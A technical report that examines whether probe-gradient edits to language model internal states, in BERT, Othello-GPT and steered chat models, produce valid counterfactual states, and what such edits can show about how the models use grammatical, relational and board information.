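# Gradient-Based Interventions on Language Model Representations: Whether the Edited States Are Valid and What They Can Show

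## What a gradient-based intervention is and what it assumes

A gradient-based intervention tests whether a language model uses some property of a text, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers train a small classifier to predict the property from the numbers the model computes at an intermediate layer. They then use the classifier's gradient to change those numbers until the classifier predicts a different value, and run the rest of the model on the changed numbers. If the model's prediction changes in the way they would expect from the new value, they take this as evidence that the model uses the property.

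*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with BERT, a Google language model that fills in masked words. Given the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", BERT predicts "opens". The verb must be singular to agree with "boy", even though the plural "keys" is closer to the gap. The classifier predicts "singular" from BERT's internal numbers for the [MASK] position. The experimenter adjusts those numbers until the classifier predicts "plural" and puts them back into BERT, which now predicts "open". In the actual experiments, Canby and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the two forms of a verb. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct form in 98.62 percent of the test sentences, so it could already do the task that the edits were meant to disrupt.

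### Internal states, probes and causal probing

A model like BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 entries, and 12 layers revise it in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is an internal state, written h in this report. Researchers also call it an embedding, an activation or a representation. In an intervention, the experimenter runs the model on a sentence up to a chosen layer, replaces h with an edited state h', and then runs the remaining layers as usual.

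The classifier, called a probe, learns from labeled examples to predict a property Z, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from h. A probe that predicts well shows that the state contains information about Z, but not that the model uses it. A vector computed from a sentence is likely to carry traces of the sentence's syntax, whether or not any later layer uses them. A powerful probe may also compute Z from other information in the state. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The cats run across the yard". A probe may predict "plural" from the model's state, but this does not establish that plurality leads the model to predict "run" over "runs".

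Causal probing is meant to close that gap by changing the property inside the model and comparing the model's predictions with and without the change. Its notation comes from the theory of causal inference, where do(X = x) means setting X to the value x rather than observing it. In causal probing, do(Z = z') stands for an operation on the internal state that changes the encoded value from z to z', here from singular to plural. Some methods erase the property instead, which Canby and colleagues write as do(Z = 0). They point out that erasure has no clear counterpart in language, since no English noun lacks grammatical number, while the plural edit clearly corresponds to the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy".

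The notation describes the change the experimenter intends. In practice, the experimenter replaces one list of 768 numbers with another, and the result may or may not be "the same state, but plural." Khorasani and colleagues caution that replacing a vector is only an intervention, although many papers call the edited state a counterfactual. In the strict sense of causal theory, a counterfactual requires rerunning the same system under the same random circumstances.

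### Where the method came from

Gradient-based interventions were in use before they had that name. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an earlier type of network that reads a sentence word by word. They trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then paused the network just after it had read the subject, moved its states slightly along the gradient of the probes' error, and let it continue reading. The share of test sentences in which the network preferred the correct verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. Because the edits always pushed toward the right answer, the experiment was as much an attempt to repair the network as to test it.

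Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used the technique to test what information a model uses. They chose ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the boy and the girl [MASK] tall", where "was" and "were" fit two different grammatical structures. For each structure, they held the probe fixed and ran gradient descent on the model's internal state until the probe's loss stopped falling. A BERT model trained to predict masked words shifted its predictions in a way that suggested it used syntax, while a version fine-tuned for answering questions did not. The ambiguity matters because both structures are legitimate readings of the input, whereas an edit that makes "boy" plural contradicts an input that still contains the singular.

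Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) introduced the term "gradient-based interventions" in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They drew on work by Kos, Fischer and Song, who used adversarial attacks (small calculated changes that make a classifier give a chosen answer) on the internal states of image-generating networks so that the networks reconstructed a picture of a different class. Davies and colleagues treated the lower layers of a language model as the encoder and the upper layers as the decoder, and attacked a probe in between. They also capped the size of the edit, which Tucker and colleagues had left unlimited. Using adversarial attacks this way raises a concern, because they were developed to make classifiers wrong, while the intervention needs the probe's new output to be correct. Tucker and colleagues anticipated this concern and described their procedure as a guided search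 among valid interpretations.

### Natural states and swaps between inputs

A natural state is an internal state that the model produces from an ordinary input without intervention. A 768-dimensional space contains far more vectors than texts ever produce, and researchers commonly picture the natural states as lying in or near a thin region of it, called the natural manifold. A state away from this region is off-manifold.

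One way to keep an edited state close to natural ones is to take the replacement from another real input. In an interchange intervention, the model processes a base input, and the experimenter replaces all or part of an internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a source input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats this as the same technique as activation patching, which is the more common name. For the sentence about the boy, the source could be the same sentence with "boys". Unlike probe-based edits, these swaps need pairs of inputs that differ in the right respect. Davies and colleagues consider it an advantage of probe-based edits that they can set combinations of properties that no available input has.

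Swapping only part of a state brings back the problem of naturalness. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its internal state is two numbers, obtained by rotating the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when these two numbers add up to more than 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), changing the first input from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "true".

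| How the state arises | Internal state | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| Input (0, 1), the base | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Input (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | false |
| Input (1, 1), the source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's first number | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base rotated back, first input swapped, rotated again | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

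Copying the first number from the source gives the wrong answer and creates a state that none of the four inputs produces. Both happen because each number in the state mixes the two inputs. If the experimenter undoes the rotation, makes the swap, and reapplies the rotation, the result is the natural state for (1, 1).

In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. With R for the rotation and D for a matrix that selects the dimensions to swap, the edited state is

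h' = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix. DAS adjusts R until the swaps change the output as a hypothesis about the model predicts. Real networks are less obliging than the toy. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that DAS and other common interventions often produce states away from the natural ones. They did not measure probe-gradient edits, so their result carries over only as a warning: if swapping values between real inputs can leave the manifold, there is little reason to expect that an edit with no source input will stay on it.

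### Three uses of gradients

DAS also uses gradients, as does a third technique with a confusingly similar name, attribution patching. A gradient measures how a quantity responds to small changes in a list of numbers. The three techniques are easiest to tell apart by how they use it.

A gradient-based intervention adjusts the internal state itself. Starting from h' = h, it repeats some version of the step

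h' ← h' − α ∇L(g(h'), z')

where g is the probe, L is the probe's loss when the desired answer is z', the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to h', and α sets the size of the step. The weights of the probe and of the model stay fixed. Nothing in this rule refers to a second input or to the states that the model normally produces.

Both DAS and gradient-based interventions use gradients to search for edits that work, but DAS trains on the model's output, while a gradient-based intervention uses only the probe's. DAS learns which directions to swap and takes the swapped values from a run on a real input. A gradient-based intervention can move the representation to any vector that satisfies the probe, within any limit the experimenter sets.

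Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed attribution patching as a fast way to estimate the effect of an interchange intervention without creating an edited state. If a swap would change an activation a to a + δ, and m is the output measure, the true effect is m(a + δ) − m(a). Attribution patching estimates it as ∇m(a) · δ, the effect the swap would have if m were linear. Two ordinary runs and one gradient computation are enough to estimate the effect of every candidate swap in the model. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation roughly 30,000-fold for one GPT-2 model on a 100-token prompt.

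Attribution patching can misestimate the effect of a swap. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make it miss components that matter, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error to nonlinear behavior in the layers after the swap. Because these are errors in estimating the effect of an intervention that nobody carried out, results on attribution patching provide little evidence about whether a probe-gradient edit yields a valid state, even though both methods are called "gradient-based".

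### What the causal reading assumes

Suppose editing the [MASK] state makes BERT switch from "opens" to "open". We need four further assumptions to conclude that BERT normally uses the subject's number to select the verb form.

The probe has to read the features that the model uses. Tucker and colleagues distinguish the features of a state that the probe uses from those that the later layers use. The two sets may overlap fully, partly or not at all. If they do not overlap, an edit can change the probe's prediction without changing the verb, even in a model that depends heavily on number. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this problem by using the gradient of the model's own output instead of a probe's, for example to raise the score of "are" and lower that of "is". This guarantees that the edit is relevant to the output, but it weakens the test, because an edit built to change the verb will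 tend to change it whether or not it acts through a representation of number.

The edit also has to change only the target property. The [MASK] state may encode the number of "keys" as well as that of "boy". If the edit alters both, or disturbs the tense or meaning of the expected verb, the experimenter cannot attribute the new prediction to the change in the subject's number. Canby and colleagues measure how well an edit leaves other properties unchanged (selectivity) and how fully it changes the target (completeness).

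A gradient-based intervention assumes that the edited state is one the model could be in. Grant and colleagues call this assumption fundamental to causal interventions in general and note that it often goes untested. Liu and Chen (2026) make the same point in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* about activation patching, DAS and edits that add an average difference between two groups of states. The assumption is harder to take for granted for probe-gradient edits, because the change is computed from the probe's gradient rather than taken from the model's run on another input. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "no region of the embedding space" that corresponds to the setting the experimenter intends.

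This matters because, during training, the later layers received only states that the earlier layers computed from training text. Their weights were adjusted to improve predictions from those states and were never tested on other vectors. The later layers will still produce an output for any vector, because their arithmetic works on any numbers. On an off-manifold state, that output may come from the usual computation, stretched a little past its normal range, or from a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. An off-manifold state can also lead an experimenter to miss something the network does compute. The toy network outputs "false" for the unnatural state (0.60, 0.94), and an experimenter who took that at face value would wrongly conclude that the network does not track its first input.

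A well-known use of probe-gradient edits suggests that they can work even on inputs far from the training data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and edited its states so that the board decoded by a probe differed by one disc. It then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The later layers evidently handled unfamiliar boards. But the labels "natural" and "unnatural" in this experiment describe boards, and an edited vector for an ordinary board may still be unlike any vector that Othello-GPT produces by itself. Correct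 moves also don't show how the model arrived at them.

The remaining assumption is that the later layers process the edited state as they process natural ones. This can fail even when the edited vector looks ordinary, because the later layers also read the states of the other tokens, which still reflect the original input. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but one layer later the probe again showed its old color. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer up to the last. Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by editing BERT's [MASK] state at the final layer, where no later layer can restore the old value from the rest of the sentence. Their experiment therefore tests only how BERT turns its final state into a word, not what the earlier layers do.

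## Choosing the probe, the attack and the size of the edit

To apply the basic procedure, researchers have to choose a layer, a token, a kind of probe, a target value for the probe's output, and an attack, which is a rule that turns the probe's gradient into an edit. Published experiments differ in almost all of these choices, so the same sentence can produce quite different edited states.

### Layer, token and training examples

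Tucker and colleagues worked with the larger version of BERT and trained probes on all 25 sets of states it computes, from the input embeddings to the last layer. Their probes predict where the words of a sentence stand in its syntax tree, so the loss depends on every word and the edit changes the states of the whole sentence. Davies and colleagues changed only the last-layer state of [MASK].

A probe for grammatical number needs only one state and a label. Davies and colleagues studied relations between words, such as the "is a" relation in "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", so their probe takes two states from the last layer. One is the state of [MASK], and the other is the state of a word that fills the gap when BERT reads the completed sentence. The probe learns to predict whether the relation holds. In half of the training examples the word is the right answer ("device"),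 and in the other half it is the answer to another prompt from the same task.

This design makes the edit harder to interpret. The attack changes both states at once, 1,536 numbers in all, but only the 768 that belong to [MASK] go back into BERT. The probe's new output therefore applies to the edited pair, and it might revert if the experimenter restored the filled-in word's original state. It is also unclear what the probe learned. BERT predicts the word from the final [MASK] state, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether that state makes the given word probable. Attacking such a probe would amount to making the word less probable, whatever information BERT encodes about the relation.

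### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the state by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), first passes the state through one or more hidden layers. Gradient-based interventions work with both, since they only need a probe with a gradient.

The main argument for linear probes is that they can compute little themselves. If a more powerful probe computes the property itself, its gradient may point toward features that the model does not use. Tucker and colleagues argue that the intervention can expose this problem, because if an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's, the probe may be using features that the model does not. They therefore tested two- and three-layer probes alongside linear ones, and found that the more complex probes did better in some cases. This check does not help when the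 model's output does change, because the edit may have disturbed something other than syntax.

Nonlinear probes are useful because a model may not store a property linearly. Davies and colleagues point to experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who erased linearly readable information from BERT's early layers and found that later layers could often recover it, probably because BERT also encodes it nonlinearly. Canby and colleagues found nonlinear gradient-based edits more reliable than the linear method AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. However, AlterRep pushes states across the boundaries of linear classifiers without using a gradient attack. Davies and colleagues also suggest comparing edits against a linear probe with edits against an MLP. If both affect the model about equally, this would support the view that the model encodes the property linearly.

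Davies and colleagues acknowledge that, because they place no constraints on the probe, they cannot guarantee much about collateral damage, meaning unwanted changes to other properties. They contrast this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains linear classifiers and removes the directions they use. INLP provably preserves the distances between states as well as possible while removing the linearly encoded property. For an attack on an MLP, they recommend limiting the size of the edit and measuring the damage by experiment.

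### From the gradient to an edit

Tucker and colleagues, who set no limit on the edit, repeat the basic gradient step with one refinement, called Adam:

h' ← h' − α · Adam(∇L(g(h'), z'))

The procedure uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each coordinate according to its recent gradients, with a step size α of 0.0001. Adam typically moves a coordinate by no more than about α per update, so a coordinate needs roughly 1,000 updates in the same direction to move by 0.1. The procedure doesn't limit how far a coordinate can move in total. It stops when 5,000 updates in a row don't lower the loss, and shorter waiting periods, down to 50 updates, gave similar results.

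The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of fixed size:

h' = h − ε · sign(∇L(g(h), z'))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. If the first three entries are 0.002, −5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1, the corresponding coordinates of the state change by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The first coordinate moves as far as the second, although the probe is 2,500 times less sensitive to the first.

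This rule makes sense if the only constraint is that no coordinate may change by more than ε. A small edit δ changes the loss by about ∇L · δ, and this dot product is lowest when every coordinate moves the full distance ε against its own gradient. The loss then falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a nonlinear probe the estimate can be poor, because the gradient changes as the coordinates move.

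Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

h⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[h⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇L(g(h⁽ᵗ⁾), z'))]

Here Π moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit, so the state stays within a box around h that extends ε to each side in every coordinate. Davies and colleagues tried 20 combinations of step size and number of steps and settled on 40 steps of size ε/10. A coordinate can reach the edge of the box in ten steps, which leaves 30 steps in which it can change direction.

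With a linear probe for a two-valued property, the signs of the gradient never change, so PGD with these settings ends in the same corner of the box as FGSM. The two attacks differ only if the probe is nonlinear or the property has more than two values. Canby and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that includes a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

The formulas above have a minus sign because the edit should lower the loss for the target value. Davies and colleagues write that the attacks minimize this loss, but they print a plus sign in both formulas. As printed, their FGSM formula would push the state away from the target. The plus sign probably comes from the original form of the attack, which raises the loss for the correct answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses a plus for that form and a minus for the form that aims at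 a chosen class. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) also uses a minus for PGD with a chosen target. For a property with two values, both forms produce the same edit, because making the probe less confident of "singular" makes it more confident of "plural". For properties with more values, the two forms can lead to different states, so reusing the printed formulas requires checking which value the loss refers to.

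### How large an edit of 0.1 is

A limit of ε = 0.1 applies to each of the 768 coordinates separately, so the state as a whole can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. FGSM moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so its edits will usually have this length.

The size of an edit can be compared with the length and variation of ordinary BERT states. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed about 12 million states from sentences in books. For the 34 sample words they list at layer 6, the states have typical lengths of 21 to 22. The variance of a single word's states across contexts, averaged over the coordinates, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 for "winked", which appears in similar contexts, and 0.58 for "once". An edit of 0.1 per coordinate is therefore about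 a third of a standard deviation for "winked" and a sixth for "once".

Davies and colleagues edited the last layer, where state vectors are shorter. Each layer of BERT ends with layer normalization, which first rescales the vector to a length of about √768, or 27.7. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports an average factor of 0.633 for the last layer, which suggests a length of roughly 17.5. The same estimate for layer 6 gives 23, slightly more than the measured lengths.

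| Limit ε | Length of the edit if every coordinate moves by ε | Share of a final-layer state's estimated length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.83 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 47% |
| 5.0 | 139 | 790% |

Davies and colleagues tried the first four limits, and 5.0 is the largest in the experiments of Canby and colleagues. At 5.0, the edit is almost eight times as long as the state, so the result can hardly resemble a natural state. At 0.1, the edit is short enough that the result could resemble one. But natural states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a short edit in a direction in which they barely vary can produce a stranger state than a long edit in another direction.

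A single limit for all coordinates also doesn't account for how much more BERT depends on some of them. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two of the 768 coordinates in every layer by setting their normalization weights to zero, and BERT's loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31 on average. Two edits of equal length can therefore have very different effects on the model. However, disabling coordinates in every layer is far more drastic than moving one by 0.1 at a single layer, so these results do not show that a probe-gradient edit would do similar damage.

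A value of ε also does not carry over from one model to another. In BERT, layer normalization keeps the lengths of the states within a narrow range. GPT-2 applies normalization at a different point, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that the lengths of its states differ greatly from BERT's and grow from layer to layer. An edit of 0.1 per coordinate could be substantial in one layer of such a model and negligible in another.

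### An experiment with 14 lexical relations

Davies and colleagues used these edits to check whether a language model's answers depend on the right information. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 14 sets of fill-in-the-blank prompts, each about one relation between words, such as "is a", "part of", "made of" or "used for". To complete the sentence about the laser, a model should rely on the "is a" relation, not on "part of" or "made of". They call a model fully competent at a task if it relies only on the right relation.

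For each relation they trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers, and they repeated the experiment with ten random probe initializations. They then edited the final [MASK] state of every test prompt once for each of the 14 relations, each time toward the answer that the relation is absent. The main results use FGSM with ε = 0.1. An edit that targets the prompt's own relation should replace the model's top predictions, and the other 13 edits should leave them unchanged. The competence score measures agreement with this pattern, averaged over all 14 edits and over the top-k predictions for k from 1 to 10.

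BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. Davies and colleagues use a baseline of 1/14, or 0.071, which is what a model would score if its predictions changed completely after every edit. They conclude that both models distinguish relevant from irrelevant relations but also rely on spurious associations between words. BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on 12 of the 14 tasks, although their average accuracy was almost the same (0.3099 and 0.3094). Across tasks, the models' difference in competence correlated moderately with their difference in accuracy (0.508, p = 0.064).

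These scores are worse than they look. By the printed formula, an edit too weak to change any prediction would score 13/14, or 0.929, because it would pass on all 13 irrelevant relations and fail only on the relevant one. BERT's score of 0.381 is the average of 14 numbers that add up to 5.33. If the relevant edits replaced every top prediction, they contributed 1 to that sum, and the irrelevant edits preserved only a third of the predictions. If the relevant edits replaced none, the irrelevant edits preserved 41 percent. Edits that should have made no difference therefore changed between 59 and 67 percent of BERT's top predictions. For RoBERTa the range is 64 to 72 percent.

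This could be because the models rely on spurious associations, because the edits damage the [MASK] state in general, or because the probes all learned to check whether a word fits the gap. Random edits of the same size would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Davies and colleagues mention random edits only at 0.3. The comparison between the models has a similar weakness, since an edit of 0.1 may disturb one more than the other.

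They chose an edit size of ε = 0.1 by trial, because at 0.3 even random edits did considerable damage, and at 0.03 or 0.01 predictions changed for only a few test examples. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that they selected 0.1 partly because it changed the model's predictions, so the changes at this size are weak evidence that the model uses the relations. Testing whether relevant edits had a larger effect than irrelevant ones at every size would be more informative, but a score averaged over both kinds of edit cannot show this.

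Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated the 14 relations as independent, although knowing that a tree has bark and leaves helps one infer what kind of thing it is. Some of the changes they counted as errors may therefore reflect sensible inferences. To limit unintended changes to other properties, they suggest adding a term to the attack's loss that penalizes changes in the output of probes for those properties. This would protect only properties with trained probes, and it would not by itself keep the state near the natural manifold.

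### Steering with probe gradients

Researchers also use probe gradients to control what a model writes. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-steering, which makes a chat model answer in one or more chosen styles at once. They train a single MLP with two hidden layers to recognize K styles from the model's internal states, and then apply

h' = h − α∇L

The loss L is the MLP's average score for the styles to avoid minus its average score for the desired ones. The edit can take one step or several, with steps that shrink over time. The update uses the full gradient, not just its signs, so it moves a coordinate further when the MLP is more sensitive to it.

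They train the MLP only on the state of the last token in a text but edit the states of all tokens, so at most positions the gradient comes from a classifier that was not trained on states from such positions. They also set no fixed limit like ε. GPT-4o-Mini rates the coherence of the resulting text, and a search picks the largest α at which the text is still coherent enough. This protects the quality of the output, but a model can write coherent text from an unnatural state.

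Oozeer and colleagues tested K-steering on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral). They compiled one set of questions for six conversational tones and another for ten debating styles. One of their comparison methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the average difference between states with and without a style. They measured how much each method raised the probability of the desired style, according to a separate classifier trained on the models' final-layer states. With one tone at a time, K-steering raised this probability by 0.37 in OLMo, 0.17 in Llama and 0.46 in Mistral, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.24 for CAA. With three tones at once, K-steering's gains shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09, still above those of CAA. CAA did better with two tones in Mistral, raising the probability by 0.12 compared with 0.09 for K-steering.

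The classifier that measures success has the same architecture as the one that guides the edit, so the two may share weaknesses that an attack can exploit. As a check, Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the texts in 15 comparisons between K-steering and CAA, using the combinations of styles for which the classifier showed the largest difference between the two methods. The language model's ratings agreed with the classifier's in ten cases and favored CAA in the other five. The steered OLMo and Llama models answered a small set of general knowledge questions as accurately as without steering, so the edits did not cause broad damage that such questions would detect.

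In one test on Llama, small steps continued to improve the results up to the maximum of ten steps, while steps with α above 3 soon made the text incoherent. The best α also depended on which layer the classifier was trained on. It was 0.7 for layer 4 and 25 for layer 27. These values can't be compared with ε, because the distance a state moves is α times the length of the gradient, which differs between classifiers and states.

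For removing a style, Oozeer and colleagues also tried an edit without a step size. They compute the gradient v of the score for the unwanted style and reflect the state across the plane perpendicular to it:

h' = h − 2 · (h · v)/(v · v) · v

A reflection doesn't change the length of the state, so it can't produce the oversized vectors that a large ε or α can. But it can still move the state a long way, by as much as twice the state's length if the state points along v. Reflection worked better than a comparable method based on average differences for six of the ten debating styles, but for none of the six tones.

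Steering a model with a probe's gradient does not always work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model gives it. The paper then compares seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the model's states to make correct answers more frequent, including the gradient of a probe's score. None of them changed the success rate consistently on new questions, though the evaluations were small and could have missed a modest effect. The added directions did affect the later states and the output, so a lack of influence does not explain the failure. A more likely reason is that the probes had picked up signs that accompany correct answers without helping to produce them.

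## Deciding what counterfactual state the edit should produce

An attack edits the model's state to make the probe output a chosen value. The notation do(Z = z') suggests a more specific target, the state the model would have had if Z had been z'. The probe can't identify that state, because it gives the same output for a vast number of states.

### One probe output, many possible states

A linear probe for a property with two values, such as grammatical number, computes a score from the state and predicts "plural" if the score is positive. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, the states with any one score fill a 767-dimensional plane, and all the states on the positive side of the boundary count as plural. The choice of attack determines which of these states the experimenter gets.

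Suppose a state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and a probe computes the score 2h₁ + h₂. The original state is (−1, 0), which scores −2, and the experimenter wants a score of +2. Suppose also that the later layers produce a plural verb only if h₁ is greater than 0.5.

| Edit | State | Probe score | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −2 | singular |
| Along the full gradient | (0.60, 0.80) | +2 | plural |
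| Along the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM | (0.33, 1.33) | +2 | singular |
| Change h₁ only | (1, 0) | +2 | plural |
| Change h₂ only | (−1, 4) | +2 | singular |

All four edits satisfy the probe equally well, but two would lead the experimenter to conclude that the model uses number to choose the verb, and the other two would suggest that it doesn't.

The target score is also unclear. The usual loss for such a probe keeps falling as the score rises, so no edited state is best and the experimenter has to choose when to stop. Tucker, Qian and Levy stopped when the loss no longer fell, while Davies and colleagues limited the size of the edit.

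Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, studied the same problem outside machine learning. In their hypothetical example, HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease, LDL cholesterol causes it, and total cholesterol combines the two. Total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of the two is high. If a drug sets it to medium with high HDL and low LDL, the probability of heart disease is 0.1. If it does so with low HDL and high LDL, the probability is 0.8. The rate in the whole population is 0.48 under the frequencies they assume, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly lower or greatly raise patients' risk. Data from a randomized trial of one drug would not show that the result depended on how the drug changed the total.

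A probe's output is computed from 768 numbers, and many combinations of those numbers give the same output. Setting the output to a chosen value is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because the effect on the model can depend on which combination produces that value. Total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, since it combines LDL and HDL and a drug can lower it by changing either one. A single gradient attack tests only one way of changing the probe's output, just as a trial of a single drug tests only one way of changing total cholesterol.

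Spirtes and Scheines consider three honest answers to the question of what the manipulation does: give the whole range of possible effects, weight the possibilities by their prior probabilities, or say "can't tell". Davies and colleagues come close to giving a range, since they report the lowest and highest competence scores across their ten probes. But each score is an average over many prompts, so it can hide cases where different probes lead to different predictions for the same prompt.

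Weighting is possible if the experimenter knows how often each combination occurs naturally. In the cholesterol example, 73 percent of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL, and the rate of heart disease among everyone with medium total cholesterol is 0.61. An interchange intervention that replaces a whole state does something similar, because it takes the new state from a real input, whose features occur together naturally. A gradient attack does not use information about these frequencies.

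Ambiguity does not always matter. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching a medium level give a probability of 0.3. They still have different effects on another disease, which depends only on HDL. This suggests testing probe-gradient edits by reaching the same probe output with several attacks and probes and comparing the model's predictions. If the predictions agree on the verb, the effect on the verb probably doesn't depend on the choice of edit, though the effect on other words still might.

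### Whether any input has the intended value

The target state is clearest when a real sentence has the intended value. For "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the experimenter can run BERT on the same sentence with "boys" and use the resulting [MASK] state as a reference for the edited one. The experimenter still has to choose which sentence to use, since "the boy and his sister" would also make the subject plural but give a different state. Replacing "boy" with "boys" is the natural choice because it changes the sentence least.

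No such reference exists for a noun without grammatical number. An experimenter can edit a representation until a probe gives a probability of 50 percent, but that output could also mean that the number is uncertain. In "The sheep [MASK] the fence", for example, the subject is either singular or plural, but the sentence doesn't show which. The lack of a clear target may help explain why methods that remove a property did poorly in the tests by Canby and colleagues.

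The experiment with 14 lexical relations has a similar difficulty. Every edit was meant to set a relation to "absent", and it is hard to say what the sentence about the laser would be like without the "is a" relation. The correct target is known for the other 13 relations. Davies and colleagues treat them as already absent from the prompt and note that setting them to "absent" should have no effect, so the correct edited state is the original state. But FGSM makes a full-sized edit even if the probe already predicts "absent", so the edited state usually ends up the full length of the edit away from the correct one.

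Sometimes the intended combination of values is absent from the model's training data, or is one that no input can have. If the combination is merely new, the experimenter can write a suitable sentence and run the model on it, but no such sentence exists for an impossible combination. The theory that Spirtes and Scheines use allows an intervention to set a variable to a value that never occurs in the population, but it assumes that the causal model specifies what that value would do. A language model's later layers give an output for every vector, but nothing specifies which vector represents an impossible combination. Davies and colleagues concede that in this situation the intended setting may correspond to no region of the embedding space.

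### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In board games, we can determine exactly which combinations can occur. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change color.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, which has eight layers and 512-dimensional states, on 20 million random legal games. Its input never included the board, but in new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Nonlinear probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's state at the latest move, with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent.

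Li and colleagues flipped a disc by applying the gradient edit only to the state of the latest move, at a starting layer and every layer after it. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. They suggest that earlier layers have not yet computed the board reliably, while a later start leaves the model too few layers to work out the new legal moves. They also tried penalizing changes to the other squares, but this did not clearly help. The average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

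Editing several layers requires a counterfactual state for each one, and separate gradient searches do not guarantee that these states are consistent with each other. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) observes that edits at several layers are hard to reconcile with a definition that locates the model's representation of the board at one layer. It suggests that the model builds and uses this representation across several layers, so controlling it may require editing more than one.

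Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on an altered board with the model's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves the model included and the legal moves it missed. The edits eliminated most of these errors, whether or not legal play could reach the board. Even a reachable board has no single correct internal state, because the model computes its state from the moves, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

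The success on unreachable boards is good evidence that the model uses its board representation in a general way. No training game contained these boards, so the later layers could not have relied on memorized positions. They seem to combine information about individual squares in much the same way whether or not the board is reachable.

But this does not show how the model behaves in positions that could occur. Researchers can study that without editing anything, by testing the model on unusual legal games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) did this by replacing some of a model's moves with random legal ones. With 10 percent of moves replaced, a model trained on random games still produced valid games 97 percent of the time, but one trained on championship games did so only 5 percent of the time.

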